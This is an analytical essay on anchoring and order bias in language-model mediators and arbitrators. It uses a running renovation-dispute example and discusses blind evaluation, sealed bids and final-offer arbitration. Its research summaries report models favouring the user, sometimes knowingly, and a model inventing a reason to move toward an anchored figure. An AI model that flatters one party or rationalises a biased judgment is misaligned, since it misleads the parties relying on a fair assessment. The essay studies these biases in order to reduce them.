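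Simple averaging would explain both results. For the temperature in Ottawa, the forecasts were 60 and 76 degrees, and their midpoint, 68, was also GPT-4's original answer. On another question, GPT-4's answer was about 235,000 without a forecast, 523,000 with one forecast and 382,000 with the other. With both, it was 454,000, almost exactly halfway between the two single-forecast answers. An AI mediator already sees two opposing figures, but the second offsets the first only if both sides exaggerate by similar amounts.

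Huang and colleagues tried a wider range of remedies on two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. None eliminated anchoring, and some made it worse. When given background facts, Llama was anchored on 51 percent of all questions, up from 35 percent. When asked to rethink its answer, Qwen was anchored on 55 percent of two-step questions, up from 43 percent. Fine-tuning the models on unanchored conversations made little difference.

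The most promising prompt told the model to set its own criteria before accepting any reference value, and included the question, "How would I assess this if no reference value is provided?" It raised the anchored share in both models on questions preceded by an unrelated number. But on two-step questions, which are closer to a party's demand, it cut the share from 38 to 19 percent in Llama and from 43 to 35 percent in Qwen. A mediator might therefore benefit from choosing its valuation method before it considers the demand, although the models in this experiment had already read the number when they chose their criteria.

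*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites a study in which models that graded answers often ignored a wrong reference answer. In another study it cites, false assurances made models worse at finding flaws in code, and instructions did not reliably restore their performance. Given these mixed results, an operator would have to test whether a warning works on the exact model and kind of dispute.

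### Asking a model to imagine that it doesn't know

Christian and Mazor (2026) test the two remedies against each other most directly, in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They compared what GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B decided when told to ignore a fact with what the same models decided when the fact was absent.

Their first experiment used 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion. They wrote each one for every combination of two genders and four races, which made 520 prompts, and added a version that mentioned neither. For each prompt, they calculated the log-odds of a yes, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of a yes and the probability of a no. The table shows how far, on average, each model's log-odds were from its own log-odds for the version without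 race or gender.

| What the model received | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, with no instruction | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| An instruction not to discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| An instruction to ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| A question about what it would have decided without knowing them | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| A redacted version later in the same conversation | 7.25 | 3.81 |

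A distance of 1.34 would raise a 50 percent chance of a yes to 79 percent, and a distance of 3.85 would raise it to 98 percent. Every instruction moved the answers further from those the models gave when the information was actually withheld, and asking the models to imagine not knowing moved the answers furthest.

Redaction within the conversation was a fairer test of whether a model can ignore information it has already seen. The researchers showed the model the full scenario, asked it to remove race and gender, and supplied a correct redaction as if the model had written it. They then told the model to consider only the redacted version. Race and gender no longer had a statistically detectable effect on the answers, but the answers were still far from those given when the model had never seen race or gender. GPT-4.1 said yes too often, and Qwen said no too often.

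The warning in the scoring test similarly stopped the size of the prior score from mattering, but it didn't return the grade to what it was without a prior score. A mediator with this fault might recommend $130,000 whether the homeowner demanded $200,000 or $500,000, but $90,000 if it saw no demand. Some of the distance in the table may come from the added wording rather than a failure to ignore the figure, because wording alone also changed GPT-4.1's scores. The cause makes little difference to an operator who wants the independent estimate.

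Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. To test how the models would use the copy's answer, the researchers gave them its response to a correctly redacted scenario. Both models mostly adopted that response. Their answers were closer to the blind ones than with no instruction or with any instruction alone, and no longer significantly favoured any group.

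The second experiment, which is closer to mediation, used 60 disputes over matters such as an overhanging tree, a loan or an inheritance. Each prompt contained both parties' accounts of the same facts and asked the model to choose a side. The researchers changed only which account belonged to the user and which came first. Both models strongly favoured the user. Making a party the user had an average effect of 9.3 in log-odds for GPT-4.1 and 16.1 for Qwen.

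Instructions didn't make the models neutral. Qwen's bias stayed above 11 under every instruction. GPT-4.1's bias fell to between 2.5 and 6.6 under most of them, but an instruction not to be "sycophantic" reversed it to −5.9, in favour of the other party. If a mediator overcorrected like this when warned about inflated demands, a homeowner with a large but genuine loss would get too little.

For the blind copy, Christian and Mazor replaced "my side" and "their side" with labels such as Person D and Person Q. GPT-4.1 followed the copy's choice in 79 percent of cases and Qwen in 85 percent. Using the blind copy left much less bias than any instruction did, but GPT-4.1 followed the copy more often when the copy favoured the user (83 percent) than when it didn't (76 percent). Christian and Mazor conclude that the models sometimes favoured the user knowingly. An operator who obtains a blind estimate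 therefore also needs a rule that limits how a model can depart from it.

The models in these experiments had to ignore race, gender or which party was the user, rather than a number, and they answered with a single word instead of an amount of money. Unlike a person's race, a demand may also contain useful information about the loss. Both models are old, so the results are only indirect evidence of how a current AI mediator would respond to a $500,000 demand.

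Tests of newer models are more encouraging but also leave doubts. Jhang described everyday situations to recent models, told them how each one turned out, and asked them to set the outcome aside and estimate how likely it had been. People usually overestimate in such tests. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and both settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash instead gave the outcome a slightly lower probability than when they forecast without knowing it. The instruction to ignore the outcome clearly affected Sonnet, whose probabilities rose by 3.9 percentage points when Jhang removed it. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), which tested nine models on 470 forecasting questions, found that telling models to use only what they knew before a certain date was no substitute for real ignorance.

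*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) had models play characters who could not hear or understand a conversation in the prompt. Five of six proprietary models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, almost never let the character reveal what was said. But Gemini 3.1 Pro went from no leaks to 21 percentage points above the rate expected from guessing after changes to the prompt's layout, character description and question. Removing from the prompt whatever the character could not perceive stopped the leaks. Keeping a fact out of a reply is also easier than keeping it out of a judgment, so a mediator could write a recommendation without mentioning $500,000 and still have moved towards it.

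### Blind evaluation, step by step

Withholding the demand needs less evidence to justify than telling the model to ignore it, because a figure that never reaches the model can't affect its answer. Operators still need to test whether they have removed every trace of the demand, how much useful information this also removes, and what happens when the demand is reintroduced. In a blind evaluation, the model values the dispute from a text without demand figures. The table shows how an operator could do this for the renovation dispute.

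| Step | What happens in the renovation dispute |
|---|---|
| 1. Label the figures | A model marks the $500,000 and the $40,000 as demand figures. It marks the invoice, receipts, quotes and contract price as evidence, and flags the surveyor's $160,000 for separate treatment |
| 2. Remove the demand figures | Software deletes the marked sums, so the homeowner now "seeks compensation" and the contractor "offers a payment" |
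| 3. Value the case in a fresh context | A new conversation, containing only the redacted submissions, allows $48,000 for the bathrooms, $7,000 for the hotel and $35,000 for the floor |
| 4. Record the independent estimate | Software stores the total of $90,000 with its parts and reasons, and nobody can edit it afterwards |
| 5. Reveal the demands | Another conversation receives the stored estimate and the full submissions |
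| 6. Log any change | The model has to give a reason for every dollar it adds or subtracts |

The fresh context matters because redaction in the same conversation failed in Christian and Mazor's experiment. The new conversation must not have access to the original file, the labelling model's notes or any memory of earlier sessions. The operator should run the new conversation many times and store both the median and the spread of the estimates. If estimates for the floor range from $15,000 to $45,000, the mediator needs to find out why the two quotes differ before it proposes anything.

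An operator can check the removal without relying on a model's opinion by putting two copies of the homeowner's submission through steps 1 and 2, one demanding $200,000 and the other $500,000. If the redacted texts match letter for letter, the demand can't affect step 3. Any difference between the final recommendations, beyond ordinary variation between runs, must then come from the last two steps.

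Those steps need strict rules, because a model that has seen the demand can invent a reason for moving towards it, as Claude did when it moved the T-shirt into the luxury category. Suppose the model in step 6 proposes raising the estimate to $115,000 because the demand "suggests more serious damage". The operator could reject this reason automatically because it cites only the demand. If the model instead finds a $6,000 receipt for furniture storage that the redaction had deleted by mistake, software can restore the receipt to the redacted file and repeat step 3, which might now produce $96,000. A model that has seen the $500,000 demand can therefore point out missing evidence but never sets its value.

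Blind evaluation discards any information the demand might contain. The Bayesian benchmark suggests that this loss is small unless the dispute has few documents.

### Hard cases

A party can convey a sum without writing the figure. If the homeowner knows that software will delete the $500,000, the submission can say that nothing less than twice the price of the renovation would be fair. Because that price is in evidence, the blind model can work out that the homeowner wants $480,000.

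The labelling model should therefore mark any phrase that specifies what a party wants, whether or not it contains a number. "Twice the price" is a demand under the test of what could make a figure false. If the homeowner asks for $1,000 for each of 500 days of disruption, the number of days is evidence, because a calendar could disprove it, but the daily rate is a demand. The blind model can then choose its own rate.

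Wording can still hint at a large demand. A homeowner who expects to ask for $500,000 may write "ruin" where one who expects to ask for less would write "damage". To test for such hints, the operator could redact pairs of submissions that describe the same loss but were written to support different demands, then ask another model which one asked for more. If the model guesses right more than half the time, the text still contains clues. Zhang measured leaks in a similar way, by pairing each scene with a matching one that hid a different fact. Some clues will be genuine arguments about the loss, though, and deleting them would leave a party unable to make its case.

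Expert estimates are harder to handle, because they are evidence, but a party has paid for them. If blind evaluation became common, the homeowner could ask the surveyor to write $400,000 at the end of the report, which would put the anchor back in the file with a professional's signature. This could work, since some recent models give a lot of weight to a source labelled as reliable. The surveyor would risk their reputation by signing an absurd total, and the homeowner has to pay for the report, but neither prevents moderate exaggeration.

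It seems best to keep the surveyor's measurements, hours and prices in the redacted file and withhold the total, which the model can calculate from them. If the report contains only a total, the operator can run step 3 with it and without it. If the model estimates $120,000 with the total and $90,000 without it, the surveyor's unexplained total is the only basis for the $30,000 difference, and the mediator can ask for the calculations or arrange a joint inspection. The comparison shows the parties what they need to investigate, though not which estimate is right.

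Some procedures don't allow an award to exceed the claim, so somebody has to know what the claimant asked for. That can be ordinary software, which compares the stored estimate with the demand after step 4. If the homeowner had demanded only $70,000, software would reduce the $90,000 to $70,000. At any demand above $90,000, it would change nothing. The same program could raise the recommendation to the contractor's offer if the offer were higher than the estimate:

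recommendation = the estimate, but no more than the demand and no less than the offer

Under this rule, a demand can only lower the recommendation, and an offer can only raise it. Claimants would still have a reason to ask for a lot, because they don't know the estimate and wouldn't want a cautious demand to limit them. But exaggerating would no longer get them more than the evidence supports. If the law limits each part of a claim separately, the program can apply the rule to the bathrooms, the hotel and the floor one at a time.

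A demand may also be the only sign of what a party needs. The contractor may have offered $40,000 because that is all the cash the business has. The homeowner may have asked for $500,000 because the family can't bear to keep living in the house. A mediator without this information could propose a fair sum that neither side would accept.

The operator can remove the sum but keep the sentence around it, so the blind model can still read that the family wants to move. The operator can also ask each party directly about deadlines, priorities and ability to pay. After step 5, the mediator can use the $40,000 to shape the terms without changing the value of the claim. It might propose $90,000, with $40,000 payable now and the rest in instalments.

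This answer is less satisfactory if the mediator expects the homeowner to refuse $90,000 and wants to offer a little more to get an agreement. Any addition rewards the homeowner for seeming hard to satisfy. The operator could cap it at, say, 10 percent of the independent estimate and show the parties both the estimate and the addition. The contractor would then see a proposal of $99,000 and know that $9,000 of it was added to get a settlement, not to compensate for damage. The homeowner would still have a reason to exaggerate, but could gain at most $9,000 by doing so.

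Finally, the labelling model has to read the demand before anyone can remove it, which could skew its labels. After seeing $500,000, it might class the surveyor's bare total of $160,000 as solid evidence because that figure looks modest by comparison. A labelling model that rewrites the submission could do more harm, for instance by describing the leaks as worse than the homeowner did.

Models also make mistakes when they redact. Christian and Mazor asked GPT-4.1 to ignore race and gender and let it write its own prompt for the blind copy. It never mentioned either one explicitly, but it left gendered pronouns in 33 percent of the prompts. Qwen did so in 78 percent. A model can also give something away by trying hard to hide it. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) told seven models to conceal a secret word while they wrote, and six avoided it so strongly that the avoidance was a clue.

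The operator can prevent most of this by limiting what the labelling model sees and does. Software first replaces every sum in the file with a code, so the model reads "We want AMOUNT 7" and "invoice for the bathrooms, AMOUNT 2". The surrounding words usually distinguish a demand from an invoice, and the size of a sum can't influence the model if it is hidden. The model only marks each code as a demand or as evidence. Software then deletes the demands and restores the sums that are evidence. Because the model never rewrites a sentence, it can't make the leaks sound worse.

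The labelling model could still miss something that only the sizes of the sums would reveal, such as a surveyor's total that exactly matches the homeowner's demand. Software can compare the amounts and flag matches for a person to check. It also has to find sums in unusual forms, such as "half a million" in words or a figure in a photographed letter. If it misses one of these, the blind model will read the demand, and the operator will record an anchored figure as the independent estimate.

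## Simultaneous disclosure, sealed bids and final offers

Blind evaluation keeps a demand from reaching the mediator. Other remedies alter the timing of the parties' figures, who sees them, or the risk of exaggerating. Simultaneous disclosure reveals both figures at once, sealed bidding hides them unless they produce a deal, and final-offer arbitration makes the arbitrator choose one of them. All three are older than language models, so most of the evidence comes from economic theory and human disputes.

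### Revealing both figures at once

A contractor who reads the $500,000 demand before replying may offer $60,000 instead of $40,000. Under simultaneous disclosure, both parties upload their figures by the same deadline and software releases them together, so neither figure can influence the other.

Simultaneous disclosure solves only a small part of the problem if the mediator still reads both figures. Suppose the mediator gives the midpoint of the demand and the offer a weight of 0.3 in its recommendation. Simultaneous disclosure prevents the contractor's extra $20,000, which would have added $3,000 to the recommendation. But the homeowner can still raise the demand from $200,000 to $500,000, which adds $45,000. A contractor who can't see the demand but expects a large one may also offer less as a precaution.

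The model also can't read the two figures simultaneously, because it receives text as a sequence. Most language models process each word using the words before it but not those after it, so the model reads the second submission with the first as context, but not the reverse.

### Order effects and how to average them out

*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the order of the evidence affects a model's legal judgment. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 read six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with one passage suggesting guilt and another suggesting innocence, and rated the probability of guilt from 1 to 10. Each model gave 720 final ratings under the basic prompt. In about half the runs, the model also had to give a rating after reading only the first passage. In an earlier study, 120 people, including judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers, had done the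 same task.

| Reader | One rating, innocence last | One rating, guilt last | Two ratings, innocence last | Two ratings, guilt last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 4.77 | 4.24 | 6.04 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.79 | 5.02 | 4.75 | 5.35 |
| People | 4.54 | 5.38 | 4.00 | 5.77 |

Both models and the people gave more weight to whatever they read last. The effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-4o, but remained statistically clear after controlling for differences between the cases. An early rating made the order matter more, increasing the gap between the two orders in GPT-5.2 from 0.23 to 0.60 points. An operator should therefore avoid asking a mediator for a provisional sum after it has read only one side.

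Prompting did not reliably reduce the order effect. Bessis and colleagues told the models to act as a legal expert, to take their time, or to be ready to justify their rating. The instruction to take their time reduced the effect in GPT-4o by 0.32 points but made no reliable difference in GPT-5.2. The instruction to be ready to justify their rating increased the effect in GPT-5.2 by 0.39 points.

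These results concern guilt and written evidence rather than two sums of money, and both models are now old. The German law students also showed almost no order effect for demands, so an order effect for evidence need not imply one for demands. But an operator can prevent either party from benefiting from the order without knowing how large the effect is. The operator runs the mediator equally often with each submission first, takes the median recommendation for each order, and averages the two medians. If the median is $104,000 when the mediator reads the homeowner last and $96,000 when it reads the contractor last, the result is $100,000, regardless of who filed first.

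Averaging the results of the two reading orders does not remove the demand's effect. If a $500,000 demand adds $30,000 in both orders, it adds $30,000 to the average too. Replies also complicate averaging, since a reply makes little sense before the submission it answers. The operator could keep that sequence and swap the parties at each stage. A large difference between the orders suggests that the evidence leaves the sum open and that a person should look at the file.

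### Sealed bids

In sealed bidding, the homeowner privately enters the lowest sum they say they would accept, and the contractor enters the highest sum they say they would pay. If the contractor's bid is at least as high as the homeowner's, software announces a settlement halfway between them. If it is lower, neither side learns the other's bid. Cybersettle, an early online service for insurance claims, popularized a form of this method. Comparing two numbers takes no judgment, so an AI mediator does not need to see the bids.

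Exaggeration now has a price, because a homeowner who asks for too much may lose a deal worth having. Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, modelled this trade-off for a buyer and a seller who each submit one sealed offer. In a dispute, the claimant is the seller, who gives up the claim in return for money. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, give the solution for the case in which each side's true limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and neither knows the other's:

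claimant's bid = 2/3 × claimant's minimum + 1/4

respondent's bid = 2/3 × respondent's maximum + 1/12

The bids meet only if the second is at least as large as the first. Subtracting one from the other shows that this requires

respondent's maximum − claimant's minimum ≥ 1/4

If the scale runs from $0 to $200,000, the parties reach a deal only when the most the contractor would pay exceeds the least the homeowner would accept by at least $50,000. If the homeowner would accept $84,000 and the contractor would pay up to $125,000, the homeowner bids $106,000 and the contractor bids $100,000. The software reports no deal, even though any sum between $84,000 and $125,000 would suit both. If the contractor would pay up to $140,000, the contractor's bid rises to $110,000 and they settle at $108,000.

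In this model, a deal is possible for half of all pairs, but their bids fail to produce one in 7/16 of those cases. The missed deals are those with the least to gain, so the parties lose only 16 percent of the total benefit. No rule does better in this example. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when it is uncertain whether any deal is possible, no voluntary procedure without an outside subsidy can secure every worthwhile deal. The loss occurs because the parties have private information and an incentive to misstate it.

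Sealed bids also limit exaggeration more than open demands do. On the $200,000 scale, a homeowner who would settle for $0 bids $50,000, while one who needs at least $150,000 bids exactly that. Homeowners with the highest minimums exaggerate least because they already have the smallest chance of a deal.

This works only if the software enforces the result. Ausubel and colleagues point out that the rule requires the parties to walk away even when the bids reveal that a deal was possible. If the parties expect another round, they have a reason to hold back in the first. After a failed round, the operator must also keep the bids out of the mediator's file. Even a message that the parties were "only $6,000 apart" would reveal roughly what each side had bid to the other side and to any mediator who read it.

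A successful sealed bid settles the dispute without establishing what the claim is worth. A homeowner who can't wait for the money may accept $60,000 for a $90,000 loss, and the software has no evidence from which to detect the shortfall.

An AI mediator can avoid some of this by proposing its blind estimate and letting each party privately answer yes or no. The software announces the answers only if both are yes. Since neither answer can change the sum, neither party gains by misrepresenting what it would accept. In the renovation dispute, the $90,000 estimate lies between the homeowner's minimum of $84,000 and the contractor's maximum of $125,000, so both would say yes, even though their sealed bids failed. But a fixed proposal misses every deal that is possible only above or only below it. In the model with limits from 0 to 1, a fixed price of 0.5 captures 75 percent of the possible benefit,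 compared with 84 percent for sealed bids. And if the homeowner expects the mediator to raise its proposal after a refusal, saying no becomes a bargaining tactic again.

### How final offers discourage exaggeration

Major League Baseball has used final-offer arbitration for players' salaries since the 1970s, and the United States has used it for some medical bills since 2022. Australia made it the default for disputes between digital platforms and news outlets. According to Kong and colleagues, the head of Australia's competition regulator said the method's main advantage was that "it stops ambit claims", meaning inflated opening demands.

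The standard theory assumes that the arbitrator forms an ideal sum from the evidence and picks the nearer offer. The claimant therefore wins if the ideal sum is above the midpoint of the two offers. With all sums in thousands of dollars,

expected award = offer + (demand − offer) × probability that the ideal sum exceeds the midpoint

Raising the demand by 1 gives the claimant 1 more in every case it wins. But it also raises the midpoint by 0.5, which turns some narrow wins into losses, and in each of those the claimant loses the whole gap between the two sides' figures. The claimant should stop raising the demand when the gain and the loss balance.

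Suppose both parties believe that the ideal sum follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and neither is averse to risk. By symmetry, each then wins half the time, and the midpoint lies at the centre of the distribution, where the probability density is 1/(σ√(2π)). The balance is

1/2 = (demand − offer) × 1/2 × 1/(σ√(2π))

so the gap is σ√(2π), or about 2.5 standard deviations. If σ is 20 and the distribution is centred on 100, the claimant asks for about 125 and the respondent offers about 75, a gap of 50.

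In final-offer arbitration, the threat of losing limits exaggeration but does not eliminate it. *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration* (Brams and Merrill, 1983) finds that the offers lie two or more standard deviations apart for most common distributions, and concludes that the procedure may fail to make the parties converge. *An Analysis of Final-Offer Arbitration* (Farber, 1980) shows that the offers move further apart as the parties become less certain of the arbitrator's view, and that the more risk-averse party makes the more reasonable offer.

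*Running it Twice (or Thrice)* (Hasday, 2018) gives an example of why uncertainty encourages extreme figures. A baseball team offers $1 million. Two of the three possible arbitrators value the player at $1.3 million and the third at $2 million. If the player asks for $1.5 million, any of them will award it. If he asks for $2.9 million, only the third will, but the average award rises to $1.63 million. If all three valued him at $1.3 million, the higher demand would always lose.

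A predictable AI arbitrator could therefore make final offers more moderate. If running the model beforehand reduced σ from 20 to 5, the gap between the parties' offers would shrink from 50 to about 12.5. Some uncertainty would remain, because the homeowner can't run the full case without the contractor's submission. Under a midpoint rule, by contrast, access to the model helps a party find the most profitable exaggeration.

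When a dispute has several issues, here the bathrooms and the floor, the arbitrator could pick a winner on each one or choose one party's whole package. Carl Stevens, who proposed final-offer arbitration in 1966, feared that packages would produce unworkable awards. Powers argues that they give the parties a reason to be reasonable on every issue. In Powers's formula, if each issue has a standard deviation of 20 and the correlation between them is 0.5, choosing by package narrows the gap between offers on each issue from about 50 to about 43. The formula assumes that both parties value a dollar equally on either issue, which may not hold for a family with no working bathroom.

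### When an anchor changes the winner

Final-offer arbitration changes what an anchor can do. Suppose the evidence supports 100, the respondent offers 60 and the claimant asks for 160. The midpoint is 110, so an unanchored arbitrator picks 60. If the two figures pull the arbitrator's ideal sum towards their midpoint with a weight of 0.3, it rises to 103, which is still below 110. A pull of this kind never changes the winner, because

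pulled ideal − midpoint = (1 − weight) × (original ideal − midpoint)

As long as the weight is less than 1, both sides of this equation have the same sign as the original difference. An arbitrator with a strong habit of splitting the difference can therefore still pick the right offer.

A pull towards only one figure can change the winner. Suppose the evidence supports 100, the claimant's 160 has a weight of 0.3 and the respondent's 60 has none. The ideal sum becomes 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 160 = 118, which is above the midpoint of 110, so the claimant gets 160. The same pull would raise the award by 18 in conventional arbitration, but here it raises the award by 100, from 60 to 160. With these two offers, the pull changes the winner whenever the evidence supports a sum between about 89 and 110.

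If both figures influence the arbitrator, the side whose figure carries more weight gains an advantage. There are reasons to expect language models to weight the figures unequally. In Owusu and Feldman's experiments, high anchors usually moved instruction-tuned models more often than low ones did, and the second submission may count for more than the first.

A very large demand can still lose. If the demand has no pull on the arbitrator's ideal sum, the claimant in this example wins with any demand below 140. With a weight of 0.3 on the demand, the limit rises to 200. Demands above that lose because each extra dollar raises the midpoint by 50 cents but the ideal sum by only 30 cents. The limit would disappear only if the weight reached 0.5. In the renovation dispute, even an arbitrator whose ideal sum had risen to $130,000 would reject the $500,000 demand, because the midpoint between it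 and the contractor's $40,000 offer is $270,000. The homeowner would get $40,000 for a loss of about $90,000.

The operator can remove the one-sided pull by having the arbitrator set a tentative award without seeing the offers. Hasday describes an existing variant that does this, night baseball arbitration, in which the offer closest to the tentative award wins. An AI arbitrator could set the tentative award, and ordinary software could compare it with the offers. The final award would still be one of the offers, but the offers couldn't influence the estimate used to choose between them.

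A search of recent preprints found no test of a language model as a final-offer arbitrator. The closest equivalent is Suttle and Lillis's simulated appeals, where swapping the order of the parties sometimes changed the winner, even for the large commercial models. In final-offer arbitration, such a change would move the award by the entire gap between the offers.

A tester could measure the anchoring directly by raising the demand in small steps until the model switches to the respondent's offer. If the model's blind estimate is 100 and the offer is 60, a switch at 140 suggests no pull from the demand, and a switch at 200 suggests a weight of 0.3. For other cases,

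weight = (midpoint at the switch − blind estimate) ÷ (demand at the switch − blind estimate)

This assumes that only the demand influences the model and that its influence stays constant. The tester should repeat the test with the submissions in reverse order.

### Do final offers converge in practice?

Field data suggest that final offers are closer together than ordinary offers but still differ. In the New Jersey wage disputes, a 2021 draft by Kong and colleagues put the average gap at 2.5 percentage points of wages when arbitrators could award any sum. In simulations of the same cases under final-offer rules, the gap was 0.9 points. But awards under final-offer rules were on average about 0.35 points from the ideal wage, compared with 0.18 points when the arbitrator was free to choose.

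The draft also supports Farber's prediction about risk. The unions were more risk-averse than the employers, made more moderate offers, and won about 63 percent of the final-offer cases. Even so, the risk made arbitration worth less to them. A homeowner with one house at stake would probably fear a loss more than a contractor with many projects would, and so might ask for less than the evidence supports.

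In baseball's final-offer arbitration, most players and teams settle before an arbitrator has to choose between their figures. Fink (2023) reports in *Team Versus Player?* that only 13 of the 240 eligible players went to a hearing in 2022. When a case does reach a hearing, the two figures can be far apart. In 2019 the pitcher Gerrit Cole asked for $13.5 million and the Houston Astros offered $11.425 million. Hasday cites another case in which a player asked for $5 million and his team offered $3 million. These examples don't show how far apart the figures are in a typical case, because hearings only take place when negotiations have failed. Baseball also has public statistics and salary tables, which make the arbitrator's view easier to predict than in a dispute over rotten joists.

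Teams have won 57 percent of hearings since 1974, but that doesn't by itself show bias towards them, because an unbiased arbitrator favours whichever side makes the more accurate offers. Fink estimated fair salaries and concluded that the teams should have won about 70 percent. Arbitrators may be keeping the record fairly even so that both sides will reappoint them. Anyone auditing an AI arbitrator should likewise compare its choices with blind estimates instead of expecting claimants to win half the time.

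Laboratory results on settlement depend on when the parties submit their final offers. In several earlier experiments, pairs settled less often under final-offer arbitration than under conventional arbitration. *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration* (Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening, 2024) notes that those experiments usually required negotiations to end before the parties submitted their final offers. The American Arbitration Association's default rules instead have the parties exchange offers two weeks before the hearing, which leaves time to settle.

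Dorobiala and colleagues tested final-offer arbitration with negotiation either before or after the final offers. In their game, one player knew whether the facts would lead to a high or low award, and the other knew only the odds. Going to arbitration cost each player 75 cents. When players saw the final offers before negotiating, disputes were 4 percentage points less common than under conventional arbitration, a difference small enough to call the two similar. When negotiations came first, disputes were 15 points more common. Final offers therefore seem to work best when both sides disclose them simultaneously and then have some time to bargain.

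This experiment can't show which procedure handles anchoring better, because a computer drew the arbitrator's preferred sum at random and the players' offers could not influence it. The theory behind the experiment shows that final offers can disadvantage the less informed player, who has to submit a figure before knowing which facts the arbitrator will hear. In the renovation dispute, the contractor would be in this position if the homeowner had looked under the floor and the contractor had not. An inspection before the deadline would reduce the disadvantage.

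*Binding Versus Final-Offer Arbitration* proposes softening the all-or-nothing choice by using final-offer rules only when the arbitrator's ideal sum lies between the two offers. If both offers are above or both are below that sum, the arbitrator awards the ideal sum. This makes it safer for a claimant to ask for less, because a demand that turns out to be too low doesn't hold down the award. In theory, the offers converge completely when the parties share the same symmetric beliefs about the arbitrator, but attempts to use this rule have not raised settlement rates by much.

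Hasday proposes having two arbitrators choose independently and awarding the midpoint if they disagree. In a worked example with offers of $3 million and $5 million, this cuts the average error from $960,000 to $480,000. Two runs of one model would not be independent, because they would share any bias the model has. An operator could still run the model twice, putting a different party first each time, and award the midpoint if the two choices conflict. This would reduce errors caused by the order of the parties, but not errors caused by a demand that pulls the model towards it in both runs.

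### What each procedure stops and costs

| Procedure | What it stops | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous disclosure | One party's figure influencing the other's | The reward for asking for more, and the demand's pull on the mediator | Little, apart from extra runs to average over both orders |
| Sealed bidding | Any influence of the bids on the mediator, if they stay out of the file | Moderate exaggeration by both sides | Missed deals (16 percent of the possible benefit in the uniform model) and a sum that ignores the evidence |
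| Final-offer arbitration | The reward for extreme demands, unless the demand's pull is very strong | Offers some distance apart, and one-sided pulls that can change the winner | Awards that may be far from the evidence, and more risk for both parties |

Final-offer arbitration suits an AI arbitrator better than an AI mediator. Parties moderate their offers because they could lose outright, and a mediator can't impose that loss. If the mediator recommended the contractor's $40,000, the homeowner could refuse. The parties could agree beforehand to be bound by the choice, but the mediator would then be acting as an arbitrator.

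Sealed bids and private answers to a proposal work without that power. An operator could start with sealed bids and, if they don't produce a deal, delete them and have the mediator propose its blind estimate. This would give the parties a second chance to settle, but some would bid less generously in the first round because they knew about it. Only a trial with real parties could show whether the second chance recovers more deals than the less generous bids lose.
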